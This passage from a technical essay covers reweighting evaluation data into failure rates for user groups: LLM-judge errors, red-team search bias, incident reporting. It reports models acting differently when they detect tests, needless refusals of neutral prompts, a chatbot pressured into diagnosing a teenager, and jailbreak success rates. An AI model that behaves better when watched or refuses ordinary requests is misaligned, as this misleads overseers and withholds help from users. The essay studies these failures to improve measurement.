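| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, separately fitted parts of the weight | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
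| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust estimate with directly fitted weights was the most accurate, and the only one whose 95% intervals came close to 95% coverage on both sets. Weighting alone did worse than no weighting, and on PRISM it was off by 25 points. The weighted estimate isn't divided by the total weight, so if the weights add up to a third too little, the estimate is a third too low. On a scale that runs to 100, this probably explains much of that error. The experiment was also easier than real use in some ways. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, the main persona ratings were true ratings with noise added, and the method assumes that the same rater would judge the same content alike in both populations.

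Double robustness also helps little when the pool barely resembles the target. In a toy example in *OTROPE* (2026), almost every labelled record had a weight near zero, so the correction term nearly vanished. The doubly robust estimate then relied almost entirely on the outcome model, with any errors left largely uncorrected.

Zhang and colleagues use predictions more cautiously. They collect signals such as a language model's verdict on every benchmark item, but have correct labels for only a small random sample. Their estimate is the labelled items' weighted score, adjusted by the difference between the signals' weighted average on the labelled items and on all items. Since both averages estimate the same quantity, a biased signal doesn't bias the estimate, and a good one reduces its variance. The researchers prove this for deployment-weighted scores, but their experiments cover only separate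 scores for each subject or difficulty level.

### Predicting one coding benchmark from another

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of reweighting on language-model benchmarks. It examines whether an evaluator can predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting results from an old one, using only the new benchmark's prompts. This would avoid the considerable work of writing tests to check each program.

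They grouped nine benchmarks into two sets. BigCodeBench formed one, with 1,140 prompts, and HumanEval and seven of its variants formed the other, with 992. The models were four versions of CodeLlama, an open family from 2023. For each set, the researchers converted the prompts to embeddings and trained an autoencoder, a neural network used here to estimate how probable a prompt is under that set. Each old prompt's weight is its probability under the new set divided by its probability under the old one. They capped the weights at the 90th percentile, normalised them, and used them to predict each set's score from results on the other.

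The average absolute error was 1.1 percentage points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the generated code resembles a reference solution. It was 2.15 points on pass@1, the share of problems the model solves at the first attempt, though they computed this only for the smallest model. Pass@1 is closer to a success rate, since code can resemble the reference and still not work.

These errors are small, but it isn't clear that the weights are the reason. The study doesn't report a baseline that simply predicts the new benchmark's score will equal the old one's. If the true averages differ by *d*, that baseline is off by *d* when predicting the first benchmark from the second and by −*d* when predicting the second from the first. The pass@1 errors, −2.2 and +2.1 points, closely match this pattern. So do the code security errors, which are about −4 points one way and +4 the other for every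 model.

For CodeBLEU, the weights may have cut the average error from about 1.7 points to 1.1. The 1.7-point figure comes from several rival methods in the study, including linear regression, whose errors were exactly equal and opposite in the two directions. Using no reweighting would probably have given the same errors. The comparison likely overstates the gain, since Shi and colleagues chose the 90th-percentile cap by looking at the same results. With other caps, errors for single models reached 5 points.

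The method of estimating the weights mattered far more than the cap. When the researchers replaced the autoencoders with Gaussian mixtures, a standard density model, the average error rose to around 30 points. The amount of data also mattered, and the worst error was 17 points when both sets were cut to 100 prompts. This was a fairly easy shift because both sets pose similar programming tasks. Shi and colleagues leave very different tasks and other programming languages to future work. In the running example, the pool and the target group differ by 9.2 points before weighting, so it would be easy to notice if a method had no effect.

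## What must be true for the weighted estimate to be right?

In the running example, reweighting turned the pooled estimate of 11.5% into the true rate of 2.3% because only the mix of prompts differs between the pool and the group's use. With real data, four conditions have to hold. The first two, familiar from the derivation of the weights, are overlap and no residual group difference, which means that the target group and other people have equal failure rates in the same context. The third is that all the sources count the same things as failures and detect them equally well. The fourth is that the system behaves in tests as it does in use.

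On average the weighted estimate comes out at $\sum_x p_g(x) f(x)$, so its error is

$$\sum_x p_g(x)\,[f(x) - f_g(x)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the failure rate that evaluators measured in a context, and $f_g(x)$ is the rate for the group in real use. More records from the same sources wouldn't reduce this error. (Incident reports cause a separate problem, since each one exists only because something went wrong.)

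### Differences between groups in the same context

A residual group difference can arise because *x* is usually a short summary such as "sensitive", and one group's sensitive prompts may be harder than another's. The system may also receive information that *x* leaves out, such as the age on an account. If *x* recorded everything the model received, and failure depended only on that input and the reply, there would be no residual group difference, because identical inputs give the same chance of a bad reply.

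*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows which differences between groups reweighting can explain. It covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from recorded features, and uses causal graphs to describe how groups can differ. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of difference | Example | Does weighting on *x* explain the gap in performance? |
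|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the features differ, but lead to the outcome in the same way | One group works fewer hours, but hours affect pay equally for everyone | Yes, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| Outcome shift: the features are the same, but lead to the outcome differently | Both groups work the same hours in the same jobs, but one earns less | No |
| Label shift: the outcome causes the features, and is more common in one group | A disease has the same symptoms in both groups but is more common in one | No |
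| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common but causes different features | A disease is equally common in both groups but has different symptoms | No |

Weighting fails under outcome shift. Suppose a model predicts that everyone with a certain job and working hours earns more than $50,000 a year. Of these people, 80% in one group and 60% in another actually do, so the model is wrong for 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. Weights based on job and hours can't correct for this difference, because everyone in the example has the same job and hours.

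Weighting can fail under covariate shift too if the model takes group membership as an input, because the model can then give different outputs for two people from different groups who have the same features. Pfohl and colleagues show that weighting still works if the model makes the best possible use of group membership, but an evaluator can rarely assume this of a real system.

To test whether *x* explains a gap, they subtract the population's performance, reweighted to the group's mix, from the group's own performance. For a failure rate, the statistic is

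$$T_g = r_g - \sum_x p_g(x)\, f(x)$$

where $r_g$ comes from the group's own representative records and $f(x)$ from the whole population. If the group fails 4.6% of the time and the reweighted population 2.3%, $T_g$ is 2.3 points. If *x* explains the whole gap, it is zero, apart from sampling error.

A $T_g$ of zero can also be misleading, because the population includes the group itself. If the group supplies half the records in every context, $T_g$ is only half the gap between the group and everyone else. If the features identify the group almost perfectly, the group's contexts contain hardly anyone else, and $T_g$ is close to zero even if the system treats the group very differently.

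The simulation by Pfohl and colleagues shows both effects. They generated 70,000 records for each kind of difference, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. For models that didn't use group membership, weighting on *x* explained the gap in performance only under covariate shift or when the features separated the groups. In the simulated outcome shift, a higher *x* made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, and a gap remained after weighting.

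They then ran the test on census survey records from California, with people divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether an adult worker earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether someone aged 65 or under with a low income had public health insurance. In the income task, features such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between groups. In the insurance task, the features generally didn't explain the difference, and telling the model each person's group improved its predictions for nearly every group.

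This would have been hard to guess in advance. The outcome's frequency varied widely between groups in both tasks, from 20% to 50% for high income and from 29% to 51% for insurance, and the insurance task had more features. Pfohl and colleagues advise choosing the features from knowledge of how the data arise, and using the test alongside ordinary results for each group.

A model can pass the test and still be unfair to one group. It may do badly on the kinds of record that the group mostly has, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. Reweighting reproduces that poor performance, so $T_g$ is zero. This is a serious limitation for a fairness audit but not for estimating a failure rate, because the group's failure rate is high and so is the weighted estimate.

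### Dialect, language and age

Chatbots can infer group membership from the way people write or from what they say about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested how much this changes the answer to the same request. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated a race or nationality and an occupation. In others, the user stated none of these but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

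One model, Gemma-3-12B, responded without doing the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, on about 29% of prompts from users who said they were Black and 19% of prompts from users who said they were White or Singaporean. After adjustment for prompt difficulty, refusals of all kinds were 7.5 percentage points more common for the stated Black profile than for the White one. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

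With no stated profile, the rate was 5% with African American English and 4% with standard English, so most of the drop seems to come from leaving out the profile, though the researchers describe the African American English result as a "dialect jailbreak". Singapore English did bring the rate below 1%. The dialect prompts were synthetic, and only the instruction was in dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

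Language can matter even more. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. If an evaluator counted unnecessary refusals as failures and reweighted GPT-5.2's English results by topic, the estimated failure rate for Swahili speakers would be too high. Ignoring language would not have biased the estimate for Gemini on this test.

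Stating a user's age also changes the answers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) compares replies to children's questions under three conditions: no sign of the user's age, indirect cues, and a system instruction that the user is aged 7 to 11. Models often needed clear information about age to give suitable answers. Two groups of children could therefore ask the same questions and have different failure rates because only one group's accounts list an age.

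The wording of a request can affect how often a system fails, even when the system has the user's age. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), researchers told a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that the user was a teenager, then asked it for recommendations. The model gave unsuitable answers more often to plain requests than to versions containing words such as "explicit" or "vulgar". A red-team set full of obviously risky words could therefore understate how often the model fails teenagers who ask in ordinary language.

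The user's persistence also matters. In one conversation from *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbots and adolescent mental health, the chatbot avoided diagnosing the teenager when the teenager accepted its limits, but when the teenager kept asking, it said by the seventh message that they had depression.

An evaluator can account for all of these differences by adding features to *x*, such as language, stated identity, account age, wording and conversation length. But each added feature leaves more contexts without any records.

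### Contexts missing from the pool

The running example has full overlap, because both sources contain all three types of prompt. Suppose instead that 5% of the target group's interactions are in Swahili, that the pool is entirely in English, and that the group's English interactions fail 2.3% of the time. The group's true failure rate could be anything from 2.2%, if no Swahili interactions fail, to 7.2%, if they all do. The plain weighted estimate gives 2.2%, because it omits the Swahili interactions, which has the same effect as counting them as successes. The self-normalised estimate gives 2.3%, because it in effect gives them the English failure rate.

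Overlap is the easiest condition to check because the check doesn't require failure labels. The evaluator looks through the group's unlabelled interactions for contexts that the pool lacks. This works only for recorded features, and sometimes the data collection method excludes a context entirely. For example, the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues leave out conversations with file attachments, so reweighting them can't recover the failure rate of a group that mostly uploads documents.

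One response is to compare groups only where they overlap. Pfohl and colleagues describe a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky that reweights two distributions to a shared mix, proportional to $p_g(x)q(x)/[p_g(x)+q(x)]$. Contexts missing from either distribution get no weight, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The shared mix is a reasonable basis for comparing two groups, but it doesn't give the target group's own failure rate. In the running example, the shared mix of the target group and the pool is 68% ordinary, 28% sensitive and 5% adversarial prompts. The failure rate on that mix is 3.5%, while the target group's own rate is 2.3%.

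Adding features to *x* therefore reduces residual group differences but makes overlap worse. If the features are detailed enough to identify the group, only the group's own records get weight, and the result is a split estimate with a corrected mix. The best features to add are those that affect failure and the pool covers well.

### What counts as a failure

Sources often define failure differently. In the Gemma results, Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 replies that didn't complete the sentence, but only 38 were explicit policy refusals. If one source counted all such replies and another counted only explicit refusals, a weighted average of the two would have no clear meaning. The failure rate also depends on the unit of counting. *SAFE-Teen* counts a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any branch of the conversation, which can give a much higher rate than counting each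 branch separately.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the right definition of failure can depend on the user. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. When the rating model had no information about the user, its average rating was about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", while for users with low vulnerability it scored 5 or 6. The researchers didn't formally check the ratings against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An evaluator can account for a difference in definitions without collecting new conversations by regrading the pool's replies under the target group's definition.

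Even with a single definition, labels contain errors. Most large evaluations use a judge, an AI model that labels each reply as a success or failure. Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity, *s*) and wrongly flags 2% of good replies (its false positive rate, *a*). The standard formula, given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), says that if the true failure rate is *r*, the share of flagged replies will on average be

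$$p = s\,r + a\,(1 - r)$$

For the target group, this is 0.90 × 2.3% + 0.02 × 97.7% = 2.07% + 1.95% = 4.0%. The estimate is 75% too high, and nearly half of the flagged replies are fine.

On the red-team set, the same judge would report a failure rate of 19.2%, close to the true rate of 19.6%, because its missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. Comparing only the totals would not reveal these errors. But weighting shifts the emphasis to ordinary prompts, where only 1% of replies fail and false alarms outnumber detected failures by about two to one.

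Solving the formula for *r* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$r = \frac{p - a}{s - a}$$

This correction turns 4.0% back into 2.3%. It also works on a weighted estimate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in every context. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of human-labelled replies. When failures are rare, small errors in these rates can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the evaluator put the false positive rate at 1% instead of 2%, the corrected estimate would be 3.4%. At 3%, it would be 1.2%. With 200 good replies in the calibration set, the standard error of the false positive rate is 1 point, so mistakes of this size would be common.

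*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *s* − *a* is then small. It also notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Reusing it across user groups requires a similar assumption, which may be false. Haq and Saldías cite research in which harm detectors flagged African American English disproportionately. If the judge's false positive rate were 4% for one group and 2% for another, and both had a true failure rate of 2.3%, the judged rates would be 6.0% and 4.0%. An auditor would then report a disparity caused entirely by the judge's errors.

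Some judges miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents in production and caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. If such a judge finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be high, and only human labels can show whether it is.

Labels are more reliable when the task is easy to grade. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used one panel of three models to label replies to two versions of each prompt. They reported a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement) between the panel and human raters on 500 replies. Each scenario came with an honest and a deceptive reference answer, which made grading easier.

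When harm depends on a group's own view, it matters who judges it. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and AI models to estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would call each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 members of each group had rated every comment. A model's single estimate of women's ratings was about as accurate as the average rating of three to five women. People estimating another group's ratings did worse than members of that group, especially when women estimated men's ratings.

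But models do less well for some small groups. On a set of chatbot conversations, the error grew for all 16 models as the target group narrowed from college graduates to women graduates and then to Black and Latino women graduates. Narrowing the group didn't always increase the error, since many models did no worse for young men than for young people as a whole. The researchers also tested how well people and models could tell which comments men and non-binary people see differently. Estimates by members of these groups had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for several models.

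In one case, a model predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment toxic, but the real figure was 89%. The model's reasoning was that the comment attacked men, so non-binary people weren't the target. An evaluator can reasonably use a model to judge harm for a large group, but for a small group it is worth paying for some labels from its members.

### Tests and real use

A system may also behave differently because a conversation looks like a test. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and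 0.89. In every commercial family, the newest model did best.

These results show that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted, or act on it. There is some evidence of unprompted awareness, however. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such remarks were so common that its tests were unreliable.

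The weighted estimate is biased only if this awareness changes how often the system fails. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested this by presenting the same tasks either as part of a safety evaluation or as messages from a live user. OLMo-3-Instruct helped with harmful requests 3.6% of the time in the evaluation version and 7.1% in the live version. If that ratio applied in every context of the running example, a weighted estimate of 2.3% would correspond to a failure rate of about 4.5% in live use.

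This was a pilot with 20 tasks, and one task produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful replies. Three other models instead refused less often in the evaluation version, by 9 to 20 points. When a second judge labelled the replies, the differences between model families mostly disappeared. The first judge assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task, while the second assessed whether the reply contained unsafe material. Even the direction of the bias can therefore depend on the definition of failure.

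Xiong and colleagues also found that tests overstated failures. They rewrote 371 role-play scenarios to look more like real requests, and deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 points across six models. However, the rewriting may also have changed the task, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with evaluation awareness. In one of their examples, the original prompt has the model play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while the new version has it advise a user who asks what to say.

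The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of being tested that is caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Developers can make the environment more realistic, but awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, because some tests pose high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. This problem matters less when estimating a user group's failure rate, since a task that never occurs in the group's use gets a weight of zero.

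Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, comes closest to matching test conditions to real use. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in replayed conversations as in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. But the earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from an older model, which may be a weakness. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models seemed more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. It isn't clear whether such traces of an earlier model affect how often a new model fails.

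### What an evaluator can check

| Condition | Can the pool and unlabelled interactions test it? | Can an anchor sample test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No residual group difference | Partly, if the pool has records from the group | Yes |
| Overlap | Yes, for recorded features | Yes |
| Same definition and measurement | Yes, if people relabel some records from every source | Yes, if people label it |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | No | Yes |

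If the pool contains only tests, it can't show how the system behaves outside testing. It also can't reveal a residual group difference if none of its records come from the group. Records from paid testers who belong to the group help only if those testers write prompts as real users do.

To test these conditions, the evaluator subtracts the weighted estimate from the failure share in an anchor sample, which is the same calculation as $T_g$. A large difference shows that at least one condition has failed, but not which one. If the same judge labels both sets of records, its false alarms raise both figures, and the comparison may not reveal them.

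A small difference between the weighted estimate and the anchor sample can also be a coincidence. Suppose the group's true failure rate is 4.6%, but the system fails half as often in tests as in use, so the pool implies 2.3%. If the judge with the 2% false positive rate labels the pool, the weighted estimate is 4.0%. This would roughly agree with an anchor sample that people had labelled correctly, because the judge's errors nearly offset the lower failure rate in tests.

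The example's anchor sample of 60 interactions is also too small to be a strong test. If the true failure rate is 2.3%, four or more failures occur about 5% of the time, so the evaluator might treat four failures as a warning. But if the true rate is double that, 4.6%, four or more failures occur only 30% of the time. The evaluator would need about 400 interactions to detect a doubling four times out of five. Outside evaluators often can't obtain any real interactions because, as OpenAI points out, labs usually can't share private conversations with them.

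### How far off could the estimate be?

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer would change if the conditions failed by a given amount. Suppose the group fails Γ times as often in every context as the pool suggests, so that $f_g(x) = \Gamma f(x)$. Then

$$r_g = \sum_x p_g(x)\,\Gamma f(x) = \Gamma \sum_x p_g(x)\, f(x)$$

and the true rate is Γ times the weighted estimate. If the ratio varies between contexts but always lies between 1/Γ and Γ, the true rate lies between the estimate divided by Γ and the estimate multiplied by Γ. The last column of the table also allows for sampling error, by applying the same calculation to the ends of the estimate's 95% interval.

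| Γ | Range around an estimate of 2.3% | Range including sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.7% to 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% to 3.5% | 1.1% to 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% to 4.6% | 0.8% to 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% to 6.9% | 0.6% to 8.8% |

Choosing Γ takes judgement, but measured differences can guide it. Gemma dodged requests about 1.5 times as often for the stated Black profile as for the other two. The judge in the example inflated the failure rate by a factor of 1.7, and OLMo-3-Instruct helped with harmful requests about twice as often when the prompt described a live user. Several problems can also combine, so a group difference of 1.5 and a testing effect of 2 would together give a factor of 3. Where one group has many failures and another has none, as with refusals in English and Swahili, no finite ratio covers the difference and the evaluator needs separate data.

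The ratio may be high in only one context. If the target group fails twice as often on sensitive prompts but no more often on other prompts, its overall rate rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. If its rate doubles only on adversarial prompts, the overall rate rises to 2.9%.

An evaluator can also work backwards from a decision. If a developer would restrict the product for any group with a failure rate above 5%, the group would have to fail about 2.2 times as often as estimated from the pool to change the decision. An anchor sample can help rule this out. If all 60 of its interactions succeed, a true rate above 4.9% is unlikely, since such a rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The evaluator could then treat values of Γ above about 2.1 as implausible.

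## Can red-team results and incident reports be reweighted into harm rates for users?

Evaluators can reweight red-team results if the records cover every attempt, even those that failed to break the system. They can't turn incident reports into rates this way, because the reports leave out interactions that went well. Reweighting also requires knowing the target mix of users and uses. Public data on chatbot use now covers topics, countries and adult age groups, but very little of what matters most for safety.

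Importance weights depend on the context *x*, so they can correct the mix of prompts in the pool. They can't correct for records that entered the pool because of how they turned out. Suppose that, within one context, a failure enters the pool with probability $s_1$ and a good reply with probability $s_0$. If the true failure rate there is *f*, the share of failures among the records is

$$\frac{s_1 f}{s_1 f + s_0 (1 - f)}$$

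If failures and good replies are equally likely to enter the data ($s_1 = s_0$), the share of failures in the data equals the true rate *f*, and weighting works as before. If a failure is ten times as likely to enter as a good reply, a true rate of 5% appears as 34%. If good replies never enter, the share is 100% whatever the true rate.

| How records enter the pool | Example | Failure share where the true rate is 5% |
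|---|---|---|
| Someone fixes the prompts in advance and keeps every result | A benchmark | 5% |
| Testers search for failures and submit what they find | A red-team exercise with up to ten tries per request | 40% |
| Someone files a report after harm has occurred | An incident database | 100% |

The red-team set in the running example belongs in the top row. Its writers ran each of the 1,000 prompts once and kept every result, which is why weighting could correct it.

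### When testers keep trying

Many red-teamers don't work from a fixed list. Suppose a tester wants a bad answer to a sensitive request and tries up to ten phrasings, each of which fails 5% of the time. The tester stops at the first failure and submits it, or submits the tenth attempt if nothing has worked. The chance of submitting a failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

which is eight times the failure rate of any single prompt. Every label is correct and every prompt really is a sensitive one, so weighting by prompt type leaves the 40% as it is.

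If testers had gathered the whole pool like this, the failure shares would be 9.6% for ordinary prompts, 40.1% for sensitive ones and 97.2% for adversarial ones. Weighting these shares by the target mix gives 16.8%, which is more than seven times the true rate and further from it than the pooled estimate of 11.5% from properly collected records. Dividing all three shares by the same number would not correct them, because the search inflates the rate almost tenfold for ordinary prompts but only about threefold for adversarial ones.

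*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in published comparisons of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety training. One study reported that its method worked on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%, but its method had 392 tries at each request, while the rival's figure came from a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

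The researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

If a model fails at least once in 10 tries on 40% of requests, its single-try failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Solving $1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.40$ gives 5%, but this works only if every request has the same chance of failing. If 40% of requests fail every time and the rest never do, the single-try rate is 40%. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% for prompt injection, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, fits any single-attempt rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, if the attempts are independent.

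Chouldechova and colleagues found this variation in Llama 2. When they increased the randomness of its replies, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose. This happened because more requests went from almost no chance of working to a small one.

The probability of a harmful reply also depends on how a query is worded. In an experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a model wrote 25 new versions of harmful queries, and this probability sometimes changed by orders of magnitude. A tester who searches through phrasings selects for unusual wording as well as luck, so users who ask for the same thing in their own words may have a much lower failure rate.

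### What the logs need to contain

Logging every attempt corrects much of this. If 100 testers follow the ten-try rule, they make about 802 attempts in total, and about 40 testers get a failure. Dividing 40 by 802 gives the correct 5%. The evaluator has to add up the attempts across testers before dividing. Averaging each tester's failure share instead gives 13%, because a tester who gets a failure on the first try has a share of 100%.

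The log should also record the stopping rule, which matters when some requests are easier to break than others. Suppose half the requests fail 10% of the time and the other half never fail, so the average is again 5%. Testers stop early on the requests that can fail and use all ten tries on the rest, which therefore supply most of the attempts and lower the overall failure rate per attempt to 3.9%. First attempts alone give the correct 5%, because nobody has yet stopped or changed approach, but they make up only about an eighth of the data in the example where every phrasing fails 5% of the time.

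Evaluators also need the testers' instructions, to see which topics the testers had to attack and whether they could build on earlier replies. In adaptive red-teaming, testers base each prompt on what they learned from the last reply, so the tenth prompt is a different kind of prompt from the first. Some users do this too, like the teenager who kept asking a chatbot for a diagnosis until it gave one. An evaluator can include the attempt number as a context feature if the group's real conversations show how often its members are on their first, second or tenth try.

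If the log is lost but the submitted prompts survive, running them again helps show whether the failures came from chance or from wording. The failure share among the submissions drops from 40% to 5% if every phrasing had a 5% chance of failing, but stays at 40% if one phrasing in twenty always fails and the others never do. Often the published figure itself can't be repaired. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because reanalysing the existing logs wasn't enough.

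### Prompts that beat an earlier model

Some developers' hard tests fall between a fixed list and a search. The prompts are fixed before the new model sees them, but someone chose them because an earlier model had failed on them. Williams and colleagues report failure rates on such prompts alongside rates in ChatGPT's real traffic. These are some of their figures for GPT-5.4:

| Type of failure | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Failure rate on the hard prompts | Hard-prompt rate divided by real rate |
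|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 61 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | 150 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,230 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 350 |

The ratios are large partly because most real conversations have nothing to do with these subjects, and partly because the test prompts are harder than usual for their subject. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributes. But the ratios vary too widely to use a single divisor like the one in OpenAI's gender bias test. Using one would also suggest that GPT-5.4 never helps with non-violent wrongdoing.

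The researchers tried a more careful conversion. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between the hard-prompt rates and real rates of three earlier models, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about two. The predictions for non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, the two types for which GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts, were too low by factors of about 16 and more than 30.

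A developer can roughly estimate real-world failure rates from hard-prompt results if the test still produces failures and the developer has real-world rates for earlier models. To do this for one user group, the developer would also need that group's past real-world failure rates.

### Why incident reports have no failure rate

Every record in an incident database is a failure, so $y_i = 1$ for all of them, and the weighted estimate is

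$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \times 1}{\sum_i w_i} = 100\%$$

for any weights at all. An evaluator can only model the number of reports. For a group with $N_g$ interactions and a failure rate of $r_g$, the expected count is

$$E[C_g] = N_g \, r_g \, \rho_g$$

where $\rho_g$ is the reporting probability, the share of the group's failures that someone reports.

Suppose two groups have 100,000 interactions each and the same failure rate of 2.3%, so each has 2,300 failures. If people report 10% of the failures in one group and 2% in the other, the counts are 230 and 46. The first count is five times the second only because of the difference in reporting. Dividing by the number of interactions doesn't correct this, because it gives rates of 0.23% and 0.046%, which are both far too low and still differ by a factor of five.

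Reports also misrepresent the mix of failures within a group, because people report some kinds more often than others. People who talk a system out of its rules have little reason to complain, because they got what they wanted. The 2,300 failures consist of 800 on ordinary prompts, 900 on sensitive ones and 600 on adversarial ones. If people report 5% of the ordinary failures, 20% of the sensitive ones and under 2% of the adversarial ones, the counts are about 40, 180 and 10. Sensitive prompts then account for 78% of the reports but only 39% of the failures.

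If the 230 reports are genuine and describe separate failures, they do set a minimum of 0.23% for the group's failure rate. If the reporting probability is plausibly between 5% and 20%, the failure rate is plausibly between 1.2% and 4.6%. A single well-documented report can also reveal a kind of failure that no test covers.

To compare two groups' failure rates, an evaluator has to assume a limit on how much their reporting probabilities differ. The ratio of failure rates is the ratio of reports per interaction divided by the ratio of reporting probabilities. If the group with 230 reports is at most three times as likely to report a failure as the group with 46, its failure rate is at least 1.7 times as high. That conclusion would be wrong in the example, because the reporting probabilities differ by a factor of five.

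To estimate the reporting probability directly, an evaluator has to find failures without relying on reports, then check how many of them were reported. At a failure rate of 2.3%, finding 200 failures would take about 8,700 random interactions, and a sample that size would already give a good estimate of the failure rate. This may still be worth doing once if reporting habits are stable enough that the estimated reporting probability can be reused.

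Another approach is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose users report 230 failures, an independent helpline records 50, and five appear in both. Users have reported a tenth of the helpline's cases, so if they report the same share of all failures, the total is 2,300. But dramatic failures are likely to reach both channels. If that raised the overlap to 15, the estimate would fall to about 770, a third of the true number.

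### Which failures reach a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) breaks the reporting probability into six steps. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. Then the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

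Because the pass rates at each step multiply, small disadvantages compound. If one group's failures pass each step 80% of the time, 26% of them end up in the database. If another group's pass each step 50% of the time, only 1.6% do, so the first group's failures are about 17 times as likely to be recorded. According to the framework, the cases most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with well-resourced, English-speaking victims who speak up.

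The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, relies mostly on press coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach it, almost all through English-language reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public attention, because a single prolific volunteer often submits many of them. One volunteer described stopping the search when new articles had nothing interesting to add or when time ran out.

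This is visible in AIAAIC, another public database, where 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. OpenAI also has a very large user base and heavy press coverage, so its incident count isn't evidence of a high failure rate.

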